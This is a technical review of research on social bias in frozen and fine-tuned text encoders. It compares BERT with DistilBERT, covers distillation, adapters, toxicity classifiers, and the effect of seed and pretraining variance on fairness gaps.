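Prompting is another useful comparison because it adapts a language model to a task without changing any weights. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) found that biases can transfer from pretrained models to prompted ones, and that none of the prompt-based remedies they tried reduced this consistently. This supports the idea that biases carry over more readily when the weights stay fixed. However, a prompted model keeps its original output layer, whereas a classifier on a frozen encoder has a new head trained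 on the target data.

### Frozen and fine-tuned text encoders

*On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* directly compares the two approaches on text. The researchers first trained RoBERTa-base on one dataset with a method for reducing bias. They then attached a new head and trained on a second dataset, with the encoder either frozen or not. Freezing the encoder might preserve the earlier bias reduction.

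The first two rows below cover hate speech on the platforms Gab and Stormfront, with news sentences that mention a social group as the harmless texts. The last row covers abusive tweets, and the researchers treat all tweets in its African American English sample as harmless.

| First dataset → second dataset | Task score, frozen | Task score, fine-tuned | Harmless texts flagged, frozen | Harmless texts flagged, fine-tuned |
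|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stormfront → Gab | F1 45.4 | F1 49.9 | 15.6% | 24.7% |
| Gab → Stormfront | F1 47.3 | F1 56.4 | 35.4% | 18.8% |
| Tweets → other tweets | Accuracy 83.3% | Accuracy 91.2% | 35.2% | 18.8% |

Freezing the encoder reduced false alarms in one transfer and nearly doubled them in the other two. The researchers suggest that a frozen encoder is less expressive, so it tends to rely on simple, misleading clues.

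Lower accuracy may be enough to explain the result on tweets. The researchers set the decision threshold where the false positive and false negative rates are equal, so both are roughly one minus the accuracy. That gives an error rate of about 16.8% for the frozen classifier and 8.8% for the fine-tuned one. Each classifier flags the dialect tweets at about 2.1 times its general error rate. Freezing therefore made the classifier worse for everyone in about the same proportion, though speakers of the dialect would still get many more false alarms.

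These encoders had already been trained to reduce bias, so the experiment cannot show how an encoder straight from pretraining would behave. The paired results on Bias in Bios do come from encoders straight from pretraining, and freezing again came with lower accuracy and a larger gap. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) also compares encoders before and after fine-tuning on those biographies, but it uses probes at each layer, which measure leakage rather than a classifier's errors.

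No one seems to have run a text version of the yellow-square experiment yet. A researcher could continue BERT's pretraining on text in which an invented group name often appears near insults, then train toxicity classifiers on data that either includes or omits harmless mentions of that name. Comparing frozen and fine-tuned encoders with each other, and with a control that never saw the altered text, would show how much of the planted association each design passes on.

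### Training a small part of the encoder

Some designs keep most of the encoder frozen but change a small part of it. They can help show whether a disparity comes from the pretrained weights or from the accuracy lost by freezing.

Ramapuram, Busbridge and Webb (2021), in *Evaluating the fairness of fine-tuning strategies in self-supervised learning*, studied batch normalisation, a step in many image networks that subtracts a mean from each feature and divides by a standard deviation. The network stores running averages of both, which can be updated without changing any trained weights. They pretrained a ResNet-50 on CelebA without labels, then trained a linear head to predict 40 attributes of the faces. For each attribute, they split the faces into those with and without it and compared the two groups' F1 scores on the other 39 attributes.

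| Updated besides the head | Worse group's F1, median over attributes | Worse group's F1, split by baldness | F1 gap, split by baldness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Normalisation statistics | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.17 |
| Statistics and skip connections | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| Everything | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.10 |

Updating the statistics recovered most of the worse group's lost performance. It narrowed the gap between bald people and others much less, so the worse group gained mainly because the classifier improved for both groups. A researcher who looked only at the worse group's score might mistake the effect of outdated statistics for a bias in the encoder's weights.

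Salman and colleagues let these statistics update in their frozen networks, so outdated values cannot explain why the square's effect persisted. Text encoders such as BERT and DistilBERT do not have this problem because they use layer normalisation, which computes the mean and standard deviation from each token's vector and stores neither.

For text, the closest equivalent is to add small trainable modules to a frozen encoder. Bui and von der Wense (2024), in *The Trade-off between Performance, Efficiency, and Fairness in Adapter Modules*, tested two kinds. Adapters are small networks inserted between the encoder's layers. LoRA adds a trainable low-rank matrix, the product of two thin ones, to some of the matrices used in self-attention. In BERT-base, their LoRA modules have about 590,000 weights, slightly fewer than a two-layer head, but unlike a head, they change the feature vectors.

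Accuracy was usually within one point of full fine-tuning and never more than about 1.7 points below it. A small head on a frozen encoder typically loses much more, so being able to change the features seems to matter more than the number of trainable weights.

Accuracy was nearly equal, but some gaps grew and others shrank. The table shows some of the larger changes, in percentage points. The figures for comments are equalized odds gaps, and those for biographies are root mean square TPR gaps.

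| Dataset and group | Encoder | All weights trained | Adapters | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw comments, religion | BERT-base | 19.4 | 21.0 | 21.7 |
| HateXplain posts, religion | RoBERTa-large | 16.7 | 20.3 | 21.5 |
| HateXplain posts, race | RoBERTa-base | 19.2 | 16.3 | 14.4 |
| Biographies, mostly female occupations | RoBERTa-base | 20.8 | 21.5 | 24.0 |
| Biographies, mostly male occupations | BERT-base | 12.4 | 11.9 | 11.3 |

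The LoRA changes in the second, third and fourth rows are three to five standard errors in size over five random seeds, so the choice of seed is unlikely to explain them. But all the seeds share the same test set, and HateXplain's test set has only 496 posts about religion. Bui and von der Wense found that the modules changed the gap little when the fully fine-tuned model's gap was small. When that gap was large, the modules sometimes made it much larger and sometimes much smaller, and neither the encoder nor the type of module reliably predicted which.

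## DistilBERT and BERT compared for gender and identity bias

DistilBERT has half of BERT's layers and was trained mainly to imitate BERT, so it could have copied BERT's associations, lost some or made them stronger. Published results conflict on which happened, in large part because the studies measure different things. DistilBERT often scores as more biased than BERT when the pretrained encoders are tested, but comparisons of fine-tuned classifiers give mixed results.

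### How DistilBERT learned from BERT

Sanh and colleagues trained DistilBERT on the same text as BERT. They hid some of the words and trained the network to predict them, using a loss with three parts. The imitation loss is low when the student matches BERT's probabilities over the whole vocabulary. If BERT gives vocabulary entry $i$ the score $u_i$ and the student gives it $v_i$, then

$$t_i = \frac{e^{u_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/T}}, \qquad s_i = \frac{e^{v_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{v_j/T}}, \qquad L_{ce} = -\sum_i t_i \log s_i .$$

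The temperature $T$ flattens both distributions, so unlikely words count for more. The masked-word loss, which BERT was also trained on, depends only on the probability of the hidden word. The cosine loss falls as the student's output vector for each token gets closer in direction to BERT's.

Suppose BERT gives "she" a probability of 80% and "he" 10% for the gap in "The nurse said … was tired". If the hidden word is "he", the masked-word loss raises the student's probability for "he". The imitation loss pulls the student's probability for "she" towards BERT's 80%, whatever the hidden word is. The temperature does not weaken this association. At $T=2$, BERT's ratio of 8 to 1 shrinks to about 2.8 to 1, but training divides the student's scores by the same $T$, so a student that matches BERT at one temperature matches it at all of them.

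DistilBERT's cosine loss is computed on the vectors that a frozen classifier would receive. If every DistilBERT vector pointed in exactly the same direction as BERT's, any bias score based on the angles between vectors would be the same for both models. DistilBERT also inherits associations from BERT before training begins, because Sanh and colleagues initialized it with every second layer of BERT.

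The DistilBERT paper measures how much each part of the training setup contributed to the average GLUE score, but not to bias. Removing the imitation loss lowered the average by 2.96 points, the cosine loss by 1.46, and the masked-word loss by only 0.31. Starting from random weights instead of BERT's lowered it by 3.69. DistilBERT's GLUE performance therefore depends more on BERT than on learning directly from the text.

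A student that imitates BERT imperfectly can be less stereotyped than BERT on some sentences and more stereotyped on others. Suppose BERT predicts "she" for a nurse 90% of the time when the text gives no other clue, and 10% of the time when an earlier clause shows that the nurse is a man. A smaller network may be unable to use that clause. The prediction that minimizes its imitation loss is then the average of BERT's predictions. If 5% of the sentences contain such a clause, the average is $0.95 \times 90 + 0.05 \times 10 = 86\%$. This student would score as slightly fairer than BERT on a bias test made of neutral sentences, but much worse on a test about male nurses.

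### What raises the gender score of a student

Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Why Knowledge Distillation Amplifies Gender Bias and How to Mitigate*, retrained DistilBERT in several ways and measured gender bias with SEAT, the Sentence Embedding Association Test. SEAT places words in neutral sentences such as "This is a …" and compares the sentence vectors. It uses the same association score $s(w, A, B)$ as WEAT, where $A$ and $B$ might be career and family words. With $X$ for the male terms and $Y$ for the female terms, the SEAT score is

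$$d = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x \in X} s(x,A,B) - \operatorname{mean}_{y \in Y} s(y,A,B)}{\operatorname{std}_{w \in X \cup Y}\, s(w,A,B)} .$$

A score of zero means no difference between the genders, and the score cannot exceed 2 when each gender has the same number of terms. Because the difference is divided by the standard deviation, a small difference can still produce a high score. If two male terms score 0.03 and 0.01 and two female terms score −0.01 and −0.03, $d$ is 1.79. Multiplying all four numbers by ten does not change $d$. SEAT therefore measures how consistently the vectors separate the genders along a stereotype rather than how far apart they are.

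To save computation, Ahn and colleagues trained their students on 30% of the original corpus, which preserved 98.7% of DistilBERT's GLUE performance. Students with fewer layers had higher average SEAT scores, with a correlation of −0.82 between the number of layers and the score. They then kept the number of layers fixed and removed one loss at a time:

| SEAT test | All three losses | No cosine loss | No imitation loss |
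|---|---|---|---|
| Career and family, names | 1.236 | 1.137 | 1.093 |
| Career and family, pronouns | 0.499 | 0.557 | 0.292 |
| Maths and arts, pronouns | 0.907 | 1.041 | 1.153 |
| Maths and arts, names | 1.428 | 1.316 | 0.139 |
| Science and arts, pronouns | 0.534 | 0.475 | 0.852 |
| Science and arts, names | 1.347 | 1.237 | 0.653 |
| Average, as reported | 0.992 | 0.960 | 0.670 |
| GLUE average | 76.7 | 76.3 | 75.2 |

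Ahn and colleagues conclude that imitating BERT's probabilities helps with general language tasks but increases gender bias. The average score supports this better than the individual tests do. (The six scores in the last column average 0.697, so the reported average of 0.670 may be a misprint.) Nearly three quarters of the fall in the average comes from one test, which associates first names with maths and arts. Scores rose on both tests that pair pronouns with school subjects. The table gives no spread over repeated training runs, so it's hard to tell which of these changes would recur.

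Whenever one of ten gendered word pairs such as "she" and "he" appears, their remedy blends the student's input vectors for the two words and trains the student to imitate BERT's output scores blended in the same proportion. This lowered the average SEAT score from 0.992 to 0.738 and left the GLUE average at 76.7. Using a teacher that had gone through a debiasing method lowered the SEAT score less, to 0.836. Blending BERT's output vectors instead of its output scores raised the SEAT score slightly, to 1.008, and Ahn and colleagues could not explain the increase.

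None of these scores comes from a classifier, and embedding scores predict downstream disparity only weakly. However, *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) found that some embedding scores correlate strongly with gaps on Bias in Bios.

### The released models

Silva, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2021), in *Towards a Comprehensive Understanding and Accurate Evaluation of Societal Biases*, tested pretrained models without fine-tuning them. One of their tests fills sentences about emotions with words for different groups and compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the sentences. The table shows the size of the difference, averaged over anger, fear, sadness and joy. All six models assigned higher probabilities to the male version for gender and the African-American version for race.

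| Original and distilled model | Gender: original | Gender: distilled | Race: original | Race: distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT and DistilBERT, uncased | 3.7 | 6.1 | 12.3 | 22.1 |
| BERT and DistilBERT, cased | 10.2 | 11.5 | 23.6 | 29.2 |
| RoBERTa and DistilRoBERTa | 4.4 | 12.6 | 20.6 | 10.8 |

Silva and colleagues call these numbers effect sizes, but values above 20 are more likely to be t statistics, which also grow with the number of sentences. Five of the six comparisons support their conclusion that distilled models are often more biased. The exception is race, where DistilRoBERTa's preference is about half that of RoBERTa. Switching from uncased BERT, which ignores capitalization, to cased BERT changes the gender figure more than distilling either version does.

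These probabilities come from the output layer that predicts words, which a developer discards when building a classifier. Silva and colleagues' WEAT scores compare vectors instead. Uncased BERT and DistilBERT have similar gender scores, at 1.47 and 1.64 for career words and within 0.04 of each other for maths and for science. For race, uncased DistilBERT scored 1.15 against BERT's 0.66, while both cased models were near zero or slightly below. Silva and colleagues distrust WEAT for transformers, partly because its maths and science tests sometimes give scores of opposite sign even though their word lists overlap.

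### Gaps in fine-tuned classifiers

Leteno, Gourru and colleagues (2024) compared BERT and DistilBERT on occupations in *An investigation of structures responsible for gender bias in BERT and DistilBERT*, a separate study from the one on transferable representations. They fine-tuned all the weights of both models on a subset of Bias in Bios with 217,197 biographies. One version had equal numbers of women and men in each occupation, and another had the original proportions but the same number of biographies. The average equalized odds difference was 0.13 with balanced data and 0.42 with imbalanced data. Because the two versions are the same size, the smaller gap cannot come from having less training data. Orgad and colleagues' subsampling did not rule out that explanation.

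The study gives one pair of figures for both models, and its formula does not specify how true and false positives are combined, so the figures are hard to compare with other studies' TPR gaps. Within individual occupations, BERT and DistilBERT had similar F-scores and were usually about equally fair. In the occupations with the greatest gender imbalance, DistilBERT's gap was the same as BERT's or smaller.

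That last result is based on very few people. The data include about 150 male paralegals. A balanced version would contain roughly 300 paralegals, and an imbalanced version of the same size would contain fewer than 50 men. If 30% of those men were in the test set, the true positive rate for male paralegals would be calculated from about 14 biographies and could have a standard error of 0.13.

Leteno and colleagues also looked for the part of the network that produces the gap. They compared each layer's attention and vectors between a model trained on balanced data and one trained on imbalanced data, using pairs of models trained on the same version of the data as a reference. Differences grew towards the top layers in every case, but changing the balance of the data added only a little, and about equally at every layer. They then switched off the twelve attention heads (parallel self-attention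 operations within a layer, unrelated to the classifier's head) one at a time. Some had a large effect on the gap for rare, imbalanced occupations, but which ones did so changed with each new round of fine-tuning. The effects varied less in DistilBERT than in BERT. No single layer or attention head was responsible for the bias in either model.

A newer study, *What's Left After Distillation?* (Mohammadshahi and Ioannou, 2024), found a larger difference between the two models. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou fine-tuned BERT-base to detect toxic posts in HateXplain, then trained a network with DistilBERT's architecture on a mixture of the true labels and BERT's probabilities. This student network learned from BERT a second time, on the target task, so the temperature below is from that training, not DistilBERT's pretraining. The groups are posts that mention gender and posts that do not, and likewise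 for race. All figures except the temperature are percentages or percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy | Equalized odds gap, gender | Demographic parity gap, gender | Equalized odds gap, race | Demographic parity gap, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 75.8 | 1.63 | 1.10 | 1.13 | 1.64 |
| DistilBERT, no teacher | 73.3 | 4.79 | 2.87 | 6.41 | 3.16 |
| DistilBERT, temperature 1 | 73.6 | 4.35 | 2.74 | 6.18 | 3.02 |
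| DistilBERT, temperature 5 | 74.1 | 2.97 | 1.23 | 3.78 | 1.97 |
| DistilBERT, temperature 9 | 73.7 | 1.28 | 0.76 | 2.99 | 1.16 |

Every student has a larger equalized odds gap than BERT for race, and all but the one at temperature 9 also have a larger gap for the other attribute. But every student that learned from BERT has smaller gaps than the one that did not. Distillation therefore appears to increase bias when the student is compared with its teacher, but to reduce it when the student is compared with a model of its own size.

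These results are limited evidence about the DistilBERT that people download, for two reasons. First, Mohammadshahi and Ioannou describe their baseline students as starting from random weights, which would leave out DistilBERT's pretraining. Second, the reported spread is surprisingly small, with no gap having a standard deviation above 0.12 points over five runs. HateXplain's standard test set has about 1,900 posts, so changing one prediction moves a group's rate by at least 0.05 points. Han and colleagues, by contrast, found standard deviations of two to four points on Jigsaw comments.

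*Fairness Metric Design Exploration in Multi-Domain Moral Sentiment Classification using Transformer-Based Models* (2025) found almost no difference between BERT and DistilBERT. Their F1 scores were 0.768 and 0.772 on one dataset and 0.685 and 0.687 on the other, and their scores on a new fairness metric differed by about 0.005. The study compares classifiers across text domains, so it provides little evidence about gender or identity bias.

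### Toxicity models and identity terms

In *Lost in Distillation*, Chvasta, Lees and colleagues (2022) give a clear example of a loss that an ordinary test does not detect. At Jigsaw, they fine-tuned BERT on Civil Comments and used it to label millions of further comments for training smaller student models. Most students were convolutional networks (CNNs), which process runs of two to six tokens. One was a small BERT, and none was DistilBERT.

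The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a model scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5. The synthetic test inserts identity terms into sentence templates and adds filler text. HateCheck is a set of short sentences written to expose specific weaknesses. The identity swaps place 23 identity terms in the same phrases.

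| Test | BERT teacher | CNN, no teacher | CNN, public data | CNN, 20 million comments | Small BERT, 20 million comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 0.981 | 0.965 | 0.970 | 0.971 | 0.958 |
| Synthetic | 0.983 | 0.923 | 0.916 | 0.943 | 0.913 |
| HateCheck | 0.701 | 0.560 | 0.575 | 0.595 | 0.531 |
| Identity swaps | 0.892 | 0.774 | 0.754 | 0.791 | 0.760 |

The distilled CNNs come within about one point of BERT on ordinary comments but fall 10 to 14 points behind on HateCheck and the identity swaps. A developer who checked only the ordinary test set would miss most of the difference.

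This loss seems to come from replacing BERT with a smaller network, whether or not that network is distilled from BERT. Chvasta and colleagues present it as a hidden drawback of distillation, but the CNN trained without a teacher does about as badly, and with 20 million comments, distillation from BERT improved the CNN on all four tests. The CNN processes at most six tokens at a time, so it has difficulty relating an identity term to a distant word that changes the meaning. DistilBERT does not have this limitation because its self-attention connects all the tokens, but the small BERT's poor results show that attention alone is not enough.

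Chvasta and colleagues also trained a larger teacher and a CNN student on proprietary data, with additional examples meant to reduce identity bias. The student scored slightly higher than its teacher on Civil Comments (0.974 against 0.969) but much lower on the identity swaps (0.854 against 0.954). The teacher gave a harmless sentence about not knowing many Black people a toxicity score of 0.16, while the student gave it 0.61. The student also gave some openly hostile sentences about Black people and asexual people much lower scores than the teacher did. These errors in both directions fit the researchers' suggestion that the students rely too much on individual words.

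The same pattern appears outside toxicity. *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding* (2023) reports that compressed BERT models match the originals on familiar data but are much less robust on unfamiliar data. Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri studied shortcuts such as misleading word patterns in sentence pairs in *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025). Distillation improved students on ordinary test data but not on data where the shortcut fails, so the gap between their results on the two kinds of data grew. A larger teacher sometimes made this worse. Starting the student from the teacher's weights, as Sanh and colleagues did with DistilBERT, was one of three remedies that helped.

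### Why the results disagree

Some studies distil BERT's general pretraining, while others distil its answers on one task. Hessenthaler, Strubell and colleagues (2022) distilled BERT on a single task in *Bridging Fairness and Environmental Sustainability in Natural Language Processing*. They fine-tuned BERT on MNLI and trained students of 1 to 12 layers to reproduce its outputs. They measured bias with WEAT, SEAT and almost two million sentence pairs such as "The physician bought a car" and "The woman bought a car". The first sentence doesn't specify gender, so the right answer is always "neutral", and any other answer counts as bias.

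Students with 6 to 12 layers were often more biased than their teachers. Limited capacity cannot explain this for the 12-layer students, which are as large as BERT. A more likely reason is that in the main experiment the students' layers started from random weights, without BERT's pretraining. When Hessenthaler and colleagues copied different layers from the teacher, both accuracy and bias changed a lot. Bias scores also varied widely between teachers that differed only in their random seed, so comparing one BERT with one DistilBERT gives weak evidence about distillation in general.

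In most of their tests, bias peaked at four layers and fell, along with accuracy, in smaller networks. The reason may be that a very small network learns few associations, while a somewhat larger one learns the common associations but not the exceptions. This might also help explain why Gonçalves and Strubell (2023), in *Understanding the Effect of Model Compression on Social Bias*, found more bias in larger models and after longer pretraining, while Ahn and colleagues found more in students with fewer layers. Ramesh, Chavan and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study on the Impact of Model Compression Techniques on Fairness*, conclude that both the pretrained model and the compression method affect fairness.

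The choice of measure can also reverse a study's conclusion. In *Can Model Compression Improve NLP Fairness?*, Xu and Hu (2022) distilled GPT-2, a text-generating model, into students with 4 to 10 layers. Smaller students produced less toxic text and chose fewer stereotyped pronouns on WinoBias, a set of sentences about occupations, but bias on StereoSet stayed roughly flat. Xu and Hu call the bias result inconclusive but say toxicity fell consistently in two sets of prompts.

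The students were also worse language models because they were trained on about a hundredth of GPT-2's data. On one set of prompts, their texts averaged about 90 to 113 units long, compared with 185 to 199 for GPT-2, and shorter texts have fewer opportunities to become toxic. A weaker model may also choose more randomly between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences, which would earn it a fairer score on a bias test. Xu and Hu acknowledge that poorer prediction could explain their results.

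Fine-tuning adds another source of variation. In Leteno and colleagues' experiment, the balance of the training data changed the gap by a factor of three, while BERT and DistilBERT differed little. Fine-tuning both encoders on the same skewed data could easily make them appear equally fair even if their pretrained vectors were not. In *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026) study larger models and treat losses of truthfulness and ethical judgement during distillation as a problem to repair afterwards, but they do not test group fairness.

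### What applies to a frozen DistilBERT

The most direct evidence about a frozen DistilBERT comes from measurements of the unadjusted encoder's vectors, including Ahn and colleagues' SEAT scores and Silva and colleagues' WEAT scores, but not from the sentence probabilities. Schröder and colleagues' probes extracted group labels about equally well from the frozen vectors of DistilBERT and BERT, though DistilBERT may associate gender with some stereotyped words more consistently. Neither finding establishes how large the gap between groups will be in a finished classifier.

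Leteno and colleagues found that DistilBERT was as fair as BERT after full fine-tuning, so the finding can't be assumed to hold for frozen vectors. The same is true of the toxicity results on HateXplain. Chvasta and colleagues' results suggest which tests to run on a frozen DistilBERT, but not what the scores would be.

A direct comparison would take little compute. A researcher could store BERT's and DistilBERT's vectors for the same biographies and train the same kind of linear head on each, first with the original gender proportions and then with balanced data. Averaging the token vectors would keep BERT from benefiting from its pooler, which DistilBERT lacks. If DistilBERT's gender gap were larger, the researcher would still need a six-layer BERT pretrained on the same text without a teacher to tell whether distillation or the smaller number of layers caused the difference.

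## Fourteen encoders on two toxicity datasets: how much the choice matters

Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Your fairness may vary*, compared 14 pretrained models (13 encoders and GPT-2) on toxicity detection. The models ranged from ALBERT, with 12 million weights, to DeBERTa-large, with 400 million. They fully fine-tuned every model, so their results do not describe frozen features. The gaps between groups varied from model to model, but they also varied between repeated runs of the same model. On the smaller dataset, the variation between runs is large enough to explain all the differences between models.

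### Gaps across the fourteen models

The two datasets were the Jigsaw comments and HateXplain, a set of posts from Twitter and Gab. Baldini and colleagues grouped the texts by whether they mention any religion, and did the same for race and gender. They mainly measured performance with balanced accuracy, because a classifier that labels every Jigsaw comment harmless is already about 92% accurate.

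| | Jigsaw | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|
| Training texts | 1,443,899 | 15,383 |
| Test texts | 97,320 | 1,924 |
| Test texts that mention religion | 3,316 | 468 |
| Spread of the equalized odds gap across models | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Spread across seeds for one model | Up to 0.05 | 0.15 or more for several models (religion) |
| Correlation of model size with the gap | −0.357 | −0.188 |

Balanced accuracy varied less than the gaps, so a developer who chose a model by accuracy alone could end up with a small gap or a large one. No size or family of models was consistently best. ELECTRA-large had the best combination of accuracy and gap for religion on Jigsaw, while SqueezeBERT, with 51 million weights, was among the best for race. DistilBERT had the best combination for religion on HateXplain.

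The negative correlations mean that larger models had slightly smaller gaps, but size explains only 13% of the variance on Jigsaw and 4% on HateXplain. The reported p-values, 0.000005 and 0.017, make the relationship look more certain than it is. They are close to the values obtained by treating each of the 154 runs (14 models with 11 seeds each) as a separate observation. Runs of the same model are not independent evidence about size, and with 14 independent models a correlation would have to exceed 0.53 in magnitude to be significant. But seed noise weakens correlations, so size may be more closely related to a model's average gap than these figures suggest.

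Baldini and colleagues conclude that no blanket statement about model size and fairness is possible. They point out that their models differ in architecture, pretraining data and training procedure as well as size, so the effect of any one of these is hard to isolate.

### Why one run per encoder cannot rank them

In full fine-tuning, the random seed sets the order of the training texts and the starting weights of the new output layers. Across 11 seeds, DeBERTa-large's equalized odds gap for religion on HateXplain ranged from 0.11 to 0.30, while its balanced accuracy stayed between 0.79 and 0.80. Depending on the seed, its gap was among the smallest or the largest of the models compared.

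A rough calculation suggests that seed noise alone could produce a ranking of models whose true gaps are identical. If a model's gap varies normally from run to run, 11 runs span about 3.2 standard deviations on average, so a spread of 0.15 implies a standard deviation of about 0.047. If 14 models all had the same true gap and this much seed noise, one run of each would typically span 3.4 standard deviations, or 0.16, compared with the 0.15 observed across models on HateXplain.

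On Jigsaw, a spread of 0.05 across seeds implies a standard deviation of 0.016, so 14 identical models would span about 0.05. The observed span is 0.10, about twice as wide, so some of the differences probably come from the models.

Single runs can rank two models in the wrong order even when the difference between them is real. If one model's true gap on HateXplain is 0.05 smaller than another's, and both have a standard deviation of 0.047 across runs, a single run of each will rank them incorrectly 23% of the time. DistilBERT's good result for religion is therefore weak evidence that it would come first again.

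More seeds do not remove the error that comes from a small test set. If half of the 468 HateXplain posts about religion are toxic, and the classifier recognises 80% of toxic posts in both groups, the difference in true positive rates has a standard error of 0.03. Jigsaw's test set is much larger but hardly reduces this error, because few of its comments both mention religion and are toxic. If a tenth of the 3,316 that mention religion are toxic, and the classifier recognises 70% of those, the standard error is about 0.026.

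This error also inflates the gap, because the gap is the larger of two absolute differences, so noise in either direction counts as unfairness. With a standard error of 0.03 in each rate, a perfectly fair classifier would show an average equalized odds gap of 0.034.

### Other choices that move the gap as much

How the groups are defined can matter more than which model is used. For one fine-tuned BERT on Jigsaw, the gap was 0.20 for comments that mention Muslims, 0.10 for those that mention Christians and 0.06 for those that mention Jewish people. That is a range of 0.14, although the estimates for the smaller groups are noisier. The gap for the combined religion category was 0.18, which doesn't show these differences.

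Adjusting a finished classifier's outputs can also have a large effect. Baldini and colleagues applied Fair Score Transformer, a method that changes the predicted probabilities as little as possible while limiting the difference between groups. It cut BERT's gap for religion on Jigsaw from 0.18 to 0.08, a change as large as the spread across the 14 models. On HateXplain it helped less, and some improvements on the validation data disappeared on the test data. The method needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works equally well with a frozen encoder.

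The amount of training data mattered too. On Jigsaw, the gap generally kept shrinking as the training set grew, even after accuracy had levelled off. On HateXplain, the gap went up and down without a clear trend.

### What freezing does to seed noise

As the first section noted, a regularised linear head on stored vectors has a single best solution, so seed noise almost disappears. To see why, suppose the training loss is $J(\theta) = L(\theta) + \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$, where $L$ is the usual log loss and $\lambda$ is positive. If two different sets of weights, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, both reached the lowest possible value $J_{min}$, their midpoint would satisfy

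$$J\Big(\frac{\theta_1+\theta_2}{2}\Big) \le J_{min} - \frac{\lambda}{4}\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert^2 ,$$

which is below the minimum and therefore impossible. Every run that converges ends at the same weights, whatever the seed.

The argument fails for a head with a hidden layer. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained a head with 64 hidden units to detect smiling from frozen ResNet-50 features of celebrity portraits. After each pass through the data, they averaged the gaps between women and men in true and false positive rates. They compared this average across 50 runs.

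The gaps of runs with the same data order but different starting weights rose and fell almost together, with an average correlation of 0.92. The correlation was 0.01 for runs that shared starting weights but not data order. The order of the most recent batches therefore determines much of the gap, even with the encoder frozen.

Ganesh and colleagues trace this to small groups, whose predictions change most often during training. On census data, extending a run from 300 passes to 3,000 did not stabilize the gap. The gaps across the last 200 passes of one run were distributed nearly the same way as those across 200 separate runs, so they suggest estimating seed noise from a single run to save compute.

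A linear head can fluctuate in the same way if its learning rate stays too high for it to converge. Researchers can avoid this by lowering the rate towards the end of training, as Han and colleagues did in their benchmark, or by using a standard logistic-regression solver.

### Training sample, pooling and layer

Even without seed noise, a frozen classifier's gap depends on its training texts, because different texts would have led to different weights. This variation is probably largest for groups with few texts. A researcher can measure it by drawing new training sets from the stored vectors, with replacement, and refitting the head on each.

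Two pooling rules could also produce different false positive rates from the same encoder, especially if one group's comments are shorter. Suppose an identity term changes its own token's vector by $\delta$ and leaves the others alone. Mean pooling then changes the feature vector by $\delta/n$ in a comment of $n$ tokens, so the term has ten times as much influence in a comment of 10 tokens as in one of 100. With the classification token, the term's influence depends instead on the encoder's attention weights. In practice, self-attention spreads the term's effect to other tokens, so the real contrast should be smaller.

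The choice of layer also matters. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) measures how easily a probe can extract gender from each layer of several encoders, using the biographies and compression rate described earlier. (The paper's formula has the ratio upside down, but in its results higher values mean gender is easier to extract.) In BERT-base, BERT-large, RoBERTa-base and the JINA embedding model, the rate fell through the early and middle layers, at some point below that of a network with random weights, then peaked in the final layer.

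BERT-base had a final-layer rate of 23.5, so someone with the vectors needs only about 0.04 bits per person to learn the gender label, instead of 1 bit. RoBERTa-base had lower rates than the BERT models. The paper concludes that larger models store more gender information, but BERT-large's final-layer rate was 23.1, slightly below BERT-base's. The two differ more clearly in the first layer, where BERT-large already had a high rate and BERT-base did not.

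Most experiments with frozen encoders use the final layer, where gender is easiest to extract. Switching to a middle layer would reduce this leakage but might also lower occupation accuracy. The study did not train occupation heads on each layer, so its results don't show which layer gives the smallest gap. Full fine-tuning greatly reduced the final-layer leakage rates, so a ranking of encoders by leakage before fine-tuning may not hold afterwards.

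Trying many layers and pooling rules can also make an encoder look fairer than it is, if researchers report the version with the smallest gap. Twelve layers and two pooling rules give 24 versions of one encoder. If the estimated gaps had independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.03, the smallest of 24 equal gaps would look about 0.06 too small. The errors are correlated in practice, so the bias would be smaller, but researchers should still choose the layer and pooling rule on validation data.

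### The encoder's own pretraining run

The released BERT comes from one pretraining run. A different random seed would have produced a different model, and freezing the encoder preserves any peculiarities of that run. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, repeated the pretraining 25 times with the same architecture and text, changing only the initial weights and the order of the data.

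They then tested gender bias in coreference resolution, training five two-layer heads on each frozen encoder. The test set had 720 sentences about 60 occupations. For each occupation, they measured how the system's decisions changed with the pronoun's gender, and correlated this with the occupation's gender balance in US employment statistics. A correlation of zero would mean that the system's errors do not follow the real gender balance.

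Accuracy was 62.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, but the bias correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the pretraining seed. Some of that variation comes from the heads, so Sellam and colleagues averaged the five scores for each encoder. These averages had a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with 0.05 for averages of randomly grouped runs. Based on these rounded figures, pretraining accounts for at least two thirds of the variance between runs. In a further check with 25 heads per encoder, two BERTs that differed only in pretraining seed had average correlations of 0.37 and 0.57, a statistically significant difference.

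If the scores are normally distributed, two BERTs chosen at random would differ by 0.2 or more on this measure about a fifth of the time. A difference of that size between BERT and another kind of encoder would therefore be weak evidence that their designs caused it.

The test itself may exaggerate the effect of pretraining. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied ten pretraining runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of text-generating models, with 14 to 410 million weights. They also found large variation in gender bias scores, but suspect that it comes from small or poorly written benchmarks rather than real differences in bias. Other features of the models were much more stable, including how well probes could extract linguistic properties from their vectors.

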